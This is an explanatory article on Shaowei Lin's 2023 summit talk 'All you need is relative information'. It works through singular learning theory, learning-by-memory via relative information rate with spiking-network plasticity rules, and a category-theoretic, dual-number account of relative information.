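# Shaowei Lin's talks at the 2023 Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit

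## What did Lin present at the summit, and what mathematics did he assume?

Shaowei Lin is a mathematician who studies the geometry of statistical models. On 26 June 2023 he gave the talk "All you need is relative information" at the Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, a two-week meeting in Berkeley, California. Singular learning theory (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, whose best parameters form a set with singular points, such as corners and crossings, where the usual statistical approximations fail. AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want while respecting their ethical principles. The summit brought together researchers from both fields, hoping to use SLT to understand what happens inside a network as it learns.

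### The summit and the record of Lin's talk

Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, invited the public to the summit on the blog of the Topos Institute, the research institute where he worked, and gave the dates as 19 June to 1 July. The first week was a course of introductory lectures called the Primer, which Topos streamed live. The second week was for research talks, which participants attended in person. The organisers' call for participants, *Singularities against the Singularity* (2023), gives 2 July as the last day and adds a weekend hackathon for building new tools. The organisers aimed the Primer at anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree, and listed Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Jesse Hoogland as speakers alongside Lin. The summit produced over 20 hours of lectures, according to *DSLT 0. Distilling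 Singular Learning Theory* (2023), an introduction to the theory that Liam Carroll wrote for the summit.

Lin had started on the subject in 2009, as a doctoral student of Bernd Sturmfels at Berkeley. His early work was on approximating the marginal likelihood, an integral over all of a model's parameters that Bayesian statisticians use to compare models. The classical formulas for approximating it usually work only for smooth models. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) followed Watanabe in turning the approximation into a problem of computational algebra and gave methods for solving it. Lin extended this work in his thesis, *Algebraic Methods for Evaluating Integrals in Bayesian Statistics* (2011). Carroll's reading list has several other theses on SLT, the earliest of which came ten years after Lin's.

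He had also used the title *All you need is relative information* before, for an online talk in September 2021, while he was working at a start-up. He gave that talk to a seminar that the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, in Leipzig, runs with UCLA. In the half on static systems, he explained how to derive a learning algorithm's error on new data from the singularities of relative information. The other half dealt with systems that change over time and have memory. In 2023 he spent only one slide on the singularities, presumably because the Primer had covered them the week before.

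The only talk at the summit documented under Lin's name is *All You Need Is Relative Information* (2023). Its 23 numbered slides are available, along with an abstract of the same title and a YouTube recording listed on Lin's web page. A Primer lecture labelled "SLT Low 4" covered the mathematics that his talk assumed. The call for participants names speakers without matching them to lectures, so the Primer lecture's speaker remains unidentified and there is no good reason to credit it to Lin.

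Most of the slides belong to two research projects, one on learning rules for networks with memory and the other on the algebra of information. Slide 3, which precedes both, has one sentence: "Level sets of relative information H(s) unlock everything else." A footnote credits Hoogland's summit lecture "Physics I: The Thermodynamics of Learning". A level set is the set of points where a function takes one fixed value, like a contour line joining points of equal height on a map. According to the abstract, the level sets give "state density functions", whose Fourier, Laplace and Mellin transforms reveal different facets of a learning algorithm and its ability to generalise. Listeners needed to know a fair amount of SLT to follow this.

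### Relative information and singular models

Suppose that data come from an unknown true distribution q, and that a model proposes a distribution p. The relative information from q to p is the average, under q, of the logarithm of q/p:

I(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ) dx

Most textbooks call relative information the Kullback–Leibler divergence or relative entropy. For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of 0.75, it is ½ log(0.5/0.75) + ½ log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.144. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.131, so relative information is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Its most important property here is that it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, as Pepin Lehalleur (2024) explains in *Singular learning theory*.

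A model in machine learning is a family of distributions, one for each setting w of its parameters. K(w) is the relative information from the true distribution to the model with parameters w. Its zeros are the parameters at which the model matches the true distribution exactly.

The data affect Bayesian learning only through a noisy copy of this landscape, Kₙ(w), which is the average of log(q/p) over a sample of n data points. The learner starts with a prior φ(w), a distribution over parameters that expresses its initial beliefs. It then multiplies the prior at each w by exp(−nKₙ(w)) and rescales the result so that the total is one, which gives the posterior. As n grows, Kₙ(w) approaches K(w), so two parameters at the same height in the landscape lose weight at about the same rate, which is why level sets matter.

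In a regular model, only one parameter setting gives the true distribution, and K curves upwards around it in every direction. The posterior then tends to a Gaussian, and classical statistics applies. A model that breaks either condition is singular. Typically, some parameters can change without changing the distribution, so the zeros of K form a line, a surface or something more complicated. The Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to small changes in the parameters, is then degenerate, because in some directions the distribution doesn't change.

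Two very small regression models show the difference. Each has two weights, x and y, and each tries to predict an output that is in truth pure noise, so the right prediction is always zero. The additive model has two independent inputs, r₁ and r₂, and predicts x·r₁ + y·r₂. The chained model has a single input r and predicts x·y·r, which makes it about the smallest possible neural network with two layers. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance one, K is half the mean squared difference between the model's predictions and the correct ones. If the inputs average zero and have a mean square of 2, the constants cancel, and

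- the additive model has K = x² + y²,
- the chained model has K = x²y².

The additive model is right only when both weights are zero, while the chained model is right whenever either weight is zero. The zeros of K for the chained model therefore form two lines that cross at the origin. K stays at zero along each line, and at the origin its matrix of second derivatives is also zero.

Lin had already used these examples in 2011. In *What is Singular Learning Theory?* (2011), a talk at the University of Chicago, he plotted exp(−Nf) for f = x² + y² and f = (xy)², at N = 1 and N = 10. A month later, he opened *Singular Learning Theory* (2011) with an integral over the unit square whose exponent behaves like x²y²/2 near the axes, and asked whether the standard Gaussian formula could approximate it. It cannot, because with two parameters that formula makes the integral shrink like 1/N, whereas the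 Chicago slides give a leading term of √(π/8) · N^(−1/2) · log N.

### Counting the parameters at each level

To measure how much of parameter space is nearly right, we can let both weights range from 0 to 1 with a uniform prior. The prior probability of a region is then its area.

For the additive model, the points where K is below some small t fill a quarter of a disc of radius √t, which has area πt/4. For the chained model, the condition x²y² < t means xy < √t. Every point with x below √t satisfies this, giving a strip of area √t. For larger x, y must stay below √t/x, and integrating this bound from x = √t to 1 adds √t · ½ log(1/t). The total area is √t(1 + ½ log(1/t)).

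At a tolerance of t = 0.0001, the area of nearly correct parameters is about 0.00008 for the additive model and 0.056 for the chained model. The chained model's area is roughly 700 times as large, though both models have two weights and can reproduce the truth exactly. When t falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the additive model's area shrinks by a factor of 100 and the chained model's by a factor of about six.

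For a very wide class of models, the volume where K is below t behaves for small t like a constant times

t^λ · (log(1/t))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is its multiplicity, which counts the logarithmic factors. The additive model has λ = 1 and m = 1, while the chained model has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. A singular model with d parameters can have a smaller λ but never a larger one, so 2λ works as an effective number of parameters. By this measure, the chained model is about as complex as a regular model with one parameter, although it has two weights.

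The state density v(t) is the rate at which this volume grows with t. It equals ∫ δ(t − K(w)) φ(w) dw, where the Dirac delta δ picks out the parameters with K(w) = t and the prior φ weights them. Differentiating the two areas gives v(t) = π/4 for the additive model and v(t) = log(1/t)/(4√t) for the chained one. As t falls to zero, the additive model's density stays constant, while the chained model's grows without limit.

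### What the transforms do

Each transform in Lin's abstract multiplies v(t) by a family of test functions and integrates. The delta makes the calculation short, because it replaces t by K(w) wherever t appears. Gerraty and Murfet (2025), in *Expectations and the Exceptional Divisor*, lay out the two that do most of the work. The Mellin transform, with powers of t as test functions, gives the zeta function of the model:

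∫ t^z v(t) dt = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw = ζ(z)

The Laplace transform, with decaying exponentials, gives the evidence integral:

∫ e^(−nt) v(t) dt = ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = Z(n)

(The Fourier transform has an oscillating exponential in the same place.) Statisticians want Z(n) because it measures how well the model, averaged over the prior, accounts for n data points, ignoring sampling noise. The factor e^(−nK) is close to one where K is well below 1/n and close to zero where K is well above it, so Z(n) is roughly the volume of parameters with K below 1/n. For n = 10,000, the additive model's evidence is π/(4n), about 0.00008, and the chained model's is about 0.05. These nearly match the areas at t = 1/n = 0.0001.

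The zeta function looks like a detour, but it is the easiest of the three objects to compute, and λ and m can be read straight off it. A term t^(λ−1) in the state density turns into a factor 1/(z + λ) in the zeta function, which blows up at z = −λ. Mathematicians call such a point a pole, and each extra logarithm in the density raises its order by one. So the largest pole of ζ sits at −λ and has order m. For the chained model the integral splits into a product of two identical pieces:

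ζ(z) = ∫ x^(2z) dx · ∫ y^(2z) dy = 1/(2z+1)²

The pole is at −1/2 and has order 2, which agrees with the volume calculation.

That worked because x²y² is a monomial, a product of powers. The sum x² + y² does not split in this way, and neither does the K of a realistic model. Resolution of singularities, a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, handles these cases. It guarantees that for any analytic K (one that a convergent power series describes near each point), there is a change of coordinates after which K is locally a monomial times a factor that never vanishes. The new coordinates stretch space unevenly, so the integral picks up a correction, the Jacobian, which is also a monomial times a factor that never vanishes.

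One step is enough for the additive model. On the half of the square where y is less than x, the substitution x = u, y = us gives K = u²(1 + s²), and the area element dx dy becomes u du ds. The u part of the zeta function is the integral of u^(2z+1) from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(2z+2) and has a pole at −1. The other half of the square gives the same pole by symmetry. In general, if K contains a coordinate to the power 2k and the Jacobian contains it to the power h, that coordinate contributes a pole at −(h+1)/(2k). λ is the smallest value of (h+1)/(2k) over all coordinates in all local patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach that value in a single patch. Here u has k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 1. In the chained model, both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so both give 1/2 and m = 2.

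A resolution soon becomes too hard to find by hand. K involves logarithms and averages over data, so much of the work is replacing it with something simpler. If a polynomial stays within constant multiples of K near K's zeros, each of its sublevel sets contains one sublevel set of K and lies inside another, so it has the same λ and m. Lin made these replacements systematic by working with an ideal, the set of all combinations of some given polynomials, and with the threshold of the whole ideal. This replaces an intractable integral with an algebraic computation.

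### From volume to free energy

The free energy of a model is minus the logarithm of its evidence, so a lower value means a better model. The volume law turns into

free energy = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

At n = 10,000 the two leading terms give 9.2 for the additive model and 2.4 for the chained one, while the exact values are about 9.5 and 3.0. For a regular model, λ log n equals (d/2) log n, which is the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. The criterion gives both models a penalty of 9.2 because each has two parameters, and this is far too large for the chained model.

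The argument so far used K, but a real learner has only the noisy Kₙ. Getting from K to Kₙ is the hard part of Watanabe's work. In Pepin Lehalleur's sketch of the proof, Kₙ in the resolved coordinates equals K minus a noise term, which is √(K/n) times a random function that stabilizes as n grows. Near the best parameters, where nK is of order one, n times the noise term is also of order one, so the noise shifts the free energy by a bounded amount and does not change λ or m. The full formula for real data adds n times the average loss at the best parameters. The theorem requires that the model contain the true distribution and depend analytically on its parameters, and that the prior not vanish at the true parameters.

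The same formula gives the error on new data, measured as the relative information from the truth to the learner's next prediction. On average, this error equals the increase in free energy when one more data point arrives. Since λ log n grows by about λ/n at each step, the expected error is about λ/n, which is 1/n for the additive model and 1/(2n) for the chained one. The level sets of K therefore govern generalisation through λ.

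"Everything else", on Lin's slide, is still an overstatement. The state density v(t) of the whole model records how much prior weight lies at each level of K but not where it lies, which can matter. The third function in Lin's Chicago plots was (y² − x³)², whose zeros form a curve with a sharp cusp at the origin. Every point on the curve is equally accurate, but the local learning coefficient is 1/2 on the smooth stretches and 5/12 at the cusp, half the 5/6 that Pepin Lehalleur lists for the unsquared function. The cusp has more parameters around it that are nearly correct, so with enough data the posterior concentrates there. A transform of v(t) gives the 5/12 but not the position of the cusp. Finding the position requires K itself and the local volumes around each of its zeros.

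Lin does not return to state densities, partition functions (another name for the evidence integral) and zeta functions until slide 22, where they appear in an open question about his algebraic project. Until then, he keeps relative information as the quantity to minimise, but replaces the fixed model of independent data points with a network that has to retain information from earlier data.

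## How can a network with memory learn by minimising relative information?

A network that processes a stream of data has to predict what comes next and select what to remember. In Part I of his slides, Lin formulates both tasks as a single minimisation of relative information. According to the talk's abstract, the purpose is to understand language models and reinforcement learning, but the slides apply the method only to spiking neural networks, whose units send discrete pulses in time, as biological neurons do.

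### Hidden variables

The slides begin with a static problem. A model p_θ(X, Z) with parameters θ describes an observed variable X and a hidden variable Z. The data contain only X, so the aim is to bring the model's distribution over X alone, p_θ(X), close to the true distribution q(X). Computing p_θ(X) means summing over every possible value of Z, which has about 10¹⁵ possible values if it consists of fifty on–off units.

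Variational inference avoids the sum by bringing in a second distribution, q(Z|X), which proposes values of Z for each X. Multiplying it by q(X) gives a joint distribution to compare with the model's. Relative information obeys a chain rule:

I(X, Z) = I(X) + I(Z|X)

The last term is the relative information from q(Z|X) to the model's own p_θ(Z|X), averaged over X. It is never negative, so I(X, Z) is an upper bound on I(X), and the two are equal when q(Z|X) matches p_θ(Z|X). To lower the bound, the learner alternates between improving q(Z|X) with θ fixed and improving θ with q(Z|X) fixed.

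The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977, closes the gap completely in each iteration by setting q(Z|X) equal to p_θ(Z|X). This requires using Bayes' rule to infer hidden causes from observations, which usually means computing the huge sum again. Shun-ichi Amari's em algorithm, in lower case, instead gives q(Z|X) its own parameters φ and looks for the best distribution in that family. (The slides call these parameters λ, which is also SLT's letter for the learning coefficient. The φ here is unrelated to the prior.) Lin prefers em as biologically more plausible "because Bayesian inversion is hard!" But if the family doesn't contain p_θ(Z|X), some gap remains, and lowering the bound may not lower I(X).

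### Memory is something the learner sets

With a time series, X becomes a sequence X₁, X₂, …, which Lin calls the environment, and Z becomes a sequence of memory states. On slide 7, Lin stresses that these are "Not latent/hidden variables!" Unlike memory, a hidden variable is normally a fact about the world, such as the illness behind a set of symptoms, so there is a right answer to infer. In *Relative inference with mutable processes* (2021), Lin calls a variable mutable if the learner knows its distribution given the data and can change that distribution. He adds that the memory need not correspond to anything hidden in the environment.

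The discriminator q_φ is a rule for setting the memory, and the generator p_θ predicts the environment and memory together. A memory is good if it helps the generator predict. Lin considers only passive learners, whose memory has no effect on the environment, and concedes that a full account of biological intelligence would have to include active ones.

The quantity to minimise is the relative information of the whole history up to time T, divided by T, as T grows. How low it can go depends on what the discriminator may consult when it sets the next memory state Zₖ₊₁:

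- with no constraint, all earlier memory states and the entire data stream, including the future,
- in online learning, all earlier memory states and the data up to time k,
- with limited memory, only Zₖ and Xₖ.

In the slides, the best achievable cost is strictly higher for online learning than for unconstrained learning, and strictly higher again with limited memory. In general, only the non-strict inequality holds, because each constraint removes options, which cannot lower the best cost but may leave it unchanged. For example, if the data are independent coin tosses, nothing is worth remembering and all three costs are equal. The 2021 post makes a weaker claim about the online case, that the gap "might not vanish". Lin's Leipzig slides treat the differences between these costs as the prices of working online and of limited memory, and add a third price for limited sensing, when the discriminator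 sees only part of the environment.

### From whole histories to a single step

The chain rule splits the relative information of a history into one term per time step. Each term measures how badly the generator predicts the next memory state and input from what came before. Suppose that q and p are both Markov, so that the next pair (Z, X) depends only on the present pair. Suppose also that q has a stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies that a further step leaves unchanged, and that the process settles into it. The average term then settles too, which gives

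lim (1/T) · I(X₁…X_T, Z₁…Z_T) = I(Z₂, X₂ | Z₁, X₁),

with the pair (Z₁, X₁) drawn from the stationary distribution. This limit is the relative information rate. In continuous time it becomes a derivative, the relative information gained per unit of time.

Lin justifies the limit by citing Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem and "mild regularity conditions". The generator must also give some probability to everything that can happen, or the rate is infinite. Few data streams satisfy the Markov assumption, but Lin applies it to X, which stands for the full state of the world, most of which the learner never sees. Stationarity matters more for learning because without it, as Lin (2021) points out in *Process learning with relative information*, an update that improves the prediction at the current step can worsen the terms for earlier steps by more than it gains.

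### A stream of copied bits

The slides contain no worked example, but here is a small one. Each bit in a stream copies the bit two steps back with probability 0.9, and otherwise is its opposite. The odd and even positions then form two separate chains, so the last bit carries no information about the next one. A model that sees only the last bit does best by predicting 50/50, which gives an average log loss of 1 bit per step (using base-2 logarithms). Of that loss, −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.469 bits, comes from the stream's own randomness, and no model can avoid it. The relative information rate is the difference, about 0.531 bits per step.

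If the learner has one bit of memory, the discriminator can store each input in it, so that Zₙ₊₁ = Xₙ. At every step the memory then holds the previous input, which the generator needs to predict the next input with the correct probability of 0.9. The generator can also predict the next memory state with certainty, because that state is a copy of the current input, which it already has, so the rate falls to zero. The inputs alone are not Markov, but the pair of input and memory is. A learner with access to the whole past and future could not achieve a lower rate, so in this case working online with one bit of memory is no disadvantage.

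### The learning loop

Someone who knows the source can choose Zₙ₊₁ = Xₙ by inspection. The learner has to find it from the stream, and Lin's method is stochastic approximation, which replaces exact gradients with noisy estimates from single samples:

1. Observe the next input Xₙ₊₁.
2. Draw the next memory state Zₙ₊₁ from q_φ(Zₙ₊₁ | Zₙ, Xₙ).
3. Use the new pair to estimate the gradient of the rate with respect to θ.
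4. Use it to estimate the gradient with respect to φ.
5. Take a small step downhill in both parameters, and repeat until they converge.

The generator's gradient is the easy one, because θ appears only in the prediction:

∇_θ rate = −E[ ∇_θ log p_θ(Z₂, X₂ | Z₁, X₁) ]

Slide 11 leaves out the minus sign. The update in *Biased stochastic approximation with mutable processes* (Lin, 2021) goes in the right direction, making what just happened more probable under the generator.

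The discriminator's gradient is harder. Changing φ changes how the memory moves from one state to the next, and over time this changes how often each memory state occurs. The stationary distribution therefore depends on φ as well. Lin differentiates it with a method from reinforcement learning and obtains

∇_φ rate = lim E[ M_T · S_T ] as T → ∞, where

M_T = Σ ∇_φ log q_φ(Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, Xₜ), summed over all t up to T,

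S_T = log( q_φ(Z_T₊₁, X_T₊₁ | Z_T, X_T) / p_θ(Z_T₊₁, X_T₊₁ | Z_T, X_T) ).

The slides call M_T "momentum" and S_T "surprise". Each term in the momentum is a direction in which moving φ would make one past memory choice more likely. If the surprise is high, the learner moves φ the other way, making the choices that led up to the surprise less likely.

The sum has to include past terms because what the learner stores in memory at one step affects how well it predicts later. In the copying stream, the bit that the discriminator stores at one step helps to predict the next input. If the learner multiplied the surprise by the newest term alone, nothing would train it to store the right bit.

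This is the policy-gradient method of reinforcement learning for an agent that tries to maximise its average reward. The discriminator is the policy and each new memory state is an action. The learner is trying to reduce surprise, so the reward is the negative of surprise, although the slides describe the method as reinforcement learning "with surprise as reward".

The learner can't compute the surprise exactly because it contains log q(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ), the log of the true probability of the new input, which the learner doesn't know. Lin shows that the learner can substitute any estimate that depends only on the inputs and not on the memory or the parameters. The memory doesn't influence the environment, so on average such a term contributes nothing to the gradient, though a poor estimate makes individual updates noisier.

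If the next memory state and the next input are independent given the present, the rate also splits in two:

rate = I(Z₂ | Z₁, X₁) + I(X₂ | Z₁, X₁)

The first part shrinks when the discriminator sets the memory as the generator predicts, which Lin calls exploitation. The second shrinks when the memory holds something that helps the generator predict the next input, which he calls exploration. These two aims can conflict early in training, when the generator's predictions are still poor. This is why Lin keeps the two sets of weights separate and expects the discriminator's weights to approach the generator's only as training goes on.

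### Discounting and convergence

Each term of the momentum averages zero given the past, so the sum behaves like a random walk and its variance grows with every step. Multiplying the old sum by a factor τ below one before adding each new term keeps the variance bounded, and Lin recommends this in the slides for "numerical stability". But it also biases the gradient, because the effect of a memory choice k steps later is now weighted by τᵏ. At τ = 0.9, an effect fifty steps later gets about 0.5% of its proper weight. This is a serious compromise for a method meant to teach networks what to remember, since moving τ closer to one reduces the bias but makes the updates noisier and convergence slower.

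Classical stochastic approximation theory requires each update, given the past, to point on average along the true gradient. Lin's updates don't, because they depend on the current state of the process. He therefore relies on the theory in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme* (Karimi, Miasojedow et al., 2019), which allows non-convex objectives and updates driven by a Markov chain.

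In *Convergence of biased stochastic approximation*, Lin (2021) lets the step sizes shrink like 1/√k and stops the algorithm at a random time. He assumes that the objective is smooth, the errors in the updates are bounded, and some auxiliary equations have well-behaved solutions. He aims to prove an upper bound on the expected squared length of the two gradients at the stopping time. The bound goes to zero as the time limit grows, or to a positive constant if the learner's approximations are too crude.

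The condition on errors is hard to meet without discounting, because if the momentum can grow without limit, the errors generally can too. The June 2021 post does not discount the momentum, but the Leipzig slides from September state that convergence requires a discount factor strictly between zero and one.

Even where the bound does go to zero, small gradients don't guarantee a useful memory. In the copying stream, for example, the discriminator could fill the memory with random bits while the generator predicts 50/50 for everything. Changing the generator alone wouldn't help because the memory is noise, and changing the discriminator alone wouldn't help because the generator ignores the memory. Both gradients are therefore zero, and the loss stays at 0.531 bits. This point is a saddle, because changing both together would lower the loss, and noise in the updates will probably dislodge the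 learner eventually. But a bound on gradients can't distinguish it from the solution with zero loss. In Lin's list of posts, the summary of another post, from June 2021, describes learning rules for spiking networks as "provably convergent to local minima", which is more than a bound on gradients can establish.

### Spiking networks and the brain

Lin and the mathematician Chris Hillar had worked on spiking networks since 2012. *Biologically Plausible Sequence Learning with Spiking Neural Networks* (Liu, Chotibut et al., 2020), which Lin and Hillar co-authored, proposed a continuous-time model whose learning rule is local, meaning that each connection changes using only information available to it. The June 2021 post on spiking networks applied the relative-information recipe to networks with memory and also derived local rules for them.

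Slide 12 of the summit talk goes on to biology, and makes claims that neither the slides nor the convergence argument supports:

- Stochastic approximation "explains the triplet rule" in spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). STDP is the experimental finding that a connection between neurons changes strength according to the order and timing of their spikes.
- The discriminator's surprise "seems to explain" how dopamine regulates learning.
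- Discounted momentum "seems to explain" adaptation, in which a neuron's response to steady input weakens, and refractoriness, the short period after a spike when a neuron can hardly fire again.

Lin gave a fuller version in December 2023, at a workshop on Bayesian statistics, as joint work with Tenzin Chan, Hillar and Sarah Marzen. In *Online Learning for Spiking Neural Networks with Relative Information Rate*, Lin (2023) specifies a model in which the claims can be examined. For each connection from neuron i to neuron j, a counter cᵢⱼ records how many times i has fired since j last fired, up to some maximum. The potential of j is a constant plus the sum of its counters, each multiplied by the weight wᵢⱼ of its connection. Neuron j fires at random, at a rate ρⱼ that grows exponentially with its potential. When it fires, its counters return to zero. The generator and the discriminator are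 two sets of connections among the same neurons.

The relative information rate now has a simple form. If a neuron fires at rate a and the generator expects rate b, it contributes a log(a/b) − a + b, averaged over the states of the network. A neuron that fires 10 times a second when the generator expects 5 contributes 10 log 2 − 5, or about 1.93 per second in natural units. Following the gradient gives a two-part rule for each generator weight:

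- while neuron j is silent, wᵢⱼ falls at the rate ηβρⱼcᵢⱼ,
- when neuron j fires, wᵢⱼ jumps up by ηβcᵢⱼ.

Here η is the step size and β sets how sharply the firing rate responds to the potential. The two parts balance on average when the generator's predicted firing rate for neuron j matches the neuron's actual rate.

This might resemble STDP because the weight change can depend on the order in which i and j fire. If i fires just before j, the counter is at one only briefly before the upward jump, so the weight increases overall. If i fires just after j, the counter stays at one until j fires again, and the weight's long decline can outweigh the jump. Lin argues that the learner doesn't need separate rules for the two orders.

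The triplet rule is a harder test. Pfister and Gerstner introduced it because models built on pairs of spikes could not explain how plasticity depends on how often the pairs repeat. It uses sets of three spikes, two from one neuron and one from the other. A rough calculation shows that Lin's rule does depend on repetition frequency. Suppose an experimenter forces the spikes and ρⱼ stays at 10 per second. In units of ηβ, if i fires 10 milliseconds after j, each cycle changes the weight by −0.9 when the pairs repeat 5 times a second and by +0.9 when they repeat 50 times a second. If i fires 10 milliseconds before j, the change is +0.9 at both frequencies. So the rule has a frequency effect only when i fires after j. Lin's slides do not compare the rule with recordings, which would be needed to find out whether this fits real neurons.

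The dopamine claim rests on a similarity of form. In the discriminator's rule, one surprise signal multiplies each connection's own momentum, much as a chemical released across a brain region could influence many synapses at once. In his 2021 post, Lin credits the idea to Danilo Rezende and Wulfram Gerstner, who suggested in 2014 that neuromodulation could carry such a novelty signal.

Lin is more cautious in the December slides than in the summit slides. He labels his accounts of the triplet rule, dopamine and refractoriness as conjectures, along with the claim that the algorithm explains ordinary STDP. The abstract for the same talk, though, says that STDP "is a consequence of this algorithm". In June he offered discounted momentum as the explanation for refractoriness, but in December he conjectures that decaying spike counters give rise to both. Neither set of slides reports a simulation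 or a trained network.

In *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent*, Dexheimer, Gaudlitz and Schmidt-Hieber (2025) study STDP in a much simpler setting than Lin's. They start from a plasticity rule and relate it to descent on a loss function, the reverse of Lin's approach. They prove that their rule finds the most active input neuron and converges exponentially fast. This supports the general idea that spike-timing rules can perform optimisation, but we can learn little from it about memory or Lin's particular rule.

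*Action-Driven Processes for Continuous-Time Control* (He and Lin, 2025) is the closest successor to the summit work. It models systems in which actions, such as the spike of a neuron, arrive at random times and change the state. It compares a process whose actions follow a policy with one whose actions arrive at rates that grow exponentially with their reward. When actions in the first process arrive fast enough, minimising the relative information between the two is approximately the same as maximising expected reward plus the randomness of the policy, a standard goal in reinforcement learning. Lin used reinforcement learning in 2023 to compute a gradient, whereas here it is the problem to solve. The paper uses spiking networks as illustrations and has no experiments. It leaves learning algorithms for such networks and the category theory of actions and states to future work.

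## Why does Lin treat relative information as algebra?

In Part I, relative information is a number that a learner tries to reduce. In Part II, Lin turns to the rules for combining it when small models are joined into larger ones. According to his abstract, he hopes to generalise relative information and then study the level sets of the generalised version, along with their transforms, in "non-statistical spaces". In his slides, he calls this project "Information Cohomology" and names Chris Hillar and the mathematician Tai-Danae Bradley as collaborators.

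The slides give no example of a non-statistical space, but an earlier post, *Motivic relative information* (Lin, 2020), does. It considers measures whose values are not ordinary weights or probabilities. Counting is a simple case. The sizes of two finite sets add when we put the sets side by side, and multiply when we form all pairs of elements. The Euler characteristic of a shape, which for a polyhedron is vertices minus edges plus faces, follows the same rules but can be negative. The usual formula for relative information takes the logarithm of a ratio, and many of these more general values have no logarithm, but rules about sums and products still make sense for them. So if a few such rules determine relative information in the ordinary case, they could replace the formula elsewhere.

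### Contexts and substitutions

Lin states the rules using category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, where an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z combine into one from X to Z. In Lin's slides, the objects are finite sets, which he calls contexts, and we can think of each as a list of possible outcomes.

Lin calls an arrow from X to Y a substitution. It refines the outcomes in X into those in Y, and consists of a map that sends each fine outcome y to the coarse outcome x it belongs to, and a conditional probability p(y|x) for each y. For a die, X could be {odd, even} and Y the six faces. The map sends 3 to "odd", and if the die is modeled as fair, the probability of 3 given "odd" is 1/3. When one substitution follows another, the conditional probabilities multiply. If X has only one outcome, a substitution from X to Y is just a probability distribution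 on Y.

A weighted context also has a weight p(x) for each outcome x. The weights need not add up to one, so they can be counts as well as probabilities. A weighted substitution divides the weight of each x among its refinements y, so that p(y) = p(y|x)p(x) and the total weight stays the same. Lin adds two weighted contexts by keeping their outcomes separate, and multiplies them by forming all pairs of outcomes and multiplying the weights. He calls a category of weighted contexts and substitutions with these two operations an information category.

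The model and the truth are two information categories, P and Q. A functor, meaning a map between categories that respects the composition of arrows, matches each part of P with its counterpart in Q. Matching contexts have the same total weight, but the model may distribute it wrongly. For a substitution f from X to Y, the conditional relative information is

I(f) = Σₓ q(x) Σ_y q(y|x) log( q(y|x) / p(y|x) ),

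where the inner sum runs over the refinements y of x. It measures how badly the model splits each coarse outcome, and weights each error by how often that outcome really occurs.

Suppose that a die shows an odd number half the time, but half of its odd rolls are 1s, and the rest are split equally between 3 and 5. Its even faces are equally likely. A fair-die model is correct about how the even rolls are distributed, but the relative information for the odd rolls is about 0.059 nats (the unit of information when using natural logarithms). Since half of all rolls are odd, I(f) is half of this, or about 0.029 nats.

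### Two quantities in one number

Every substitution now comes with two quantities, the total weight a and the relative information b. Lin stores them together as a dual number, a + bε, where ε² = 0. Dual numbers multiply like this:

(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε

The term bdε² disappears. The remaining terms have the form of the product rule of calculus, which is why dual numbers can compute derivatives. For example, (3 + ε)² = 9 + 6ε, and 6 is the derivative of x² at x = 3.

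To make the dual numbers into a category, Lin takes the numbers a as objects and gives each one arrows that start and end at a, labelled by b. They have to be loops because a substitution doesn't change the total weight. Relative information then becomes a functor from P to the dual numbers, which sends each context to its total weight and each substitution to a + bε. Four rules describe it:

- Chain rule: when one substitution follows another, their information adds.
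- Sum rule: when two substitutions sit side by side, both their weights and their information add.
- Product rule: when two substitutions act independently, their dual numbers multiply, so the information is ad + bc.
- Localisation: if the model and the truth have the same conditional probabilities, the information is zero.

The fair coin from the earlier example, which a model expects to land heads three times in four, has a relative information of ½ ln(4/3), or about 0.144 nats, so it corresponds to 1 + 0.144ε. Two independent tosses correspond to (1 + 0.144ε)² = 1 + 0.288ε. Applying the original formula to the four outcomes of two tosses also gives ln(4/3), or about 0.288.

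With probabilities, every total is one, so the product rule reduces to addition. The totals matter once the weights are counts. If 100 tosses split 50–50 where the model expected 75–25, the dual number is 100 + 14.4ε. Following each of those tosses with another toss of the same kind gives (100 + 14.4ε)(1 + 0.144ε) = 100 + 28.8ε.

The product rule is redundant because it follows from the chain and sum rules, as Lin (2025) notes in *Relative Information and the Dual Numbers*. In the example of the two coins, the first toss contributes 0.144 of information. The second toss has two branches, one after heads and one after tails. Each branch has a true weight of one half, so it contributes 0.072. Adding the branches by the sum rule gives 0.144, and adding the two stages by the chain rule gives 0.288. The likeness to calculus comes from the way information adds up over stages and branches.

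### Which parts were new?

Lin took the idea of a weighted substitution from Baez and Fritz (2014), in *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy*. They describe a system in an unknown state, an apparatus that measures it, and a hypothesis about the state given the reading. Relative information measures the error in the hypothesis, and for two measurements in succession the errors add. Baez and Fritz proved that, up to a constant factor, relative information is the only functor that meets three conditions:

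- it is zero when the hypothesis is correct,
- it turns a random choice between two measurements into the corresponding weighted average,
- in a limit it may suddenly drop but never suddenly rise.

Their proof shows where the logarithm comes from. Let g(α) be the information when an event is certain but the model gave it probability α. If the model assigns the probability in two stages, α and then β, the conditions force g(αβ) = g(α) + g(β). The third condition allows only solutions that are multiples of −ln α. That condition is necessary, because Baez and Fritz found a functor that satisfies the other two without a logarithm. This functor is zero when the model and the truth allow exactly the same outcomes, and infinite otherwise.

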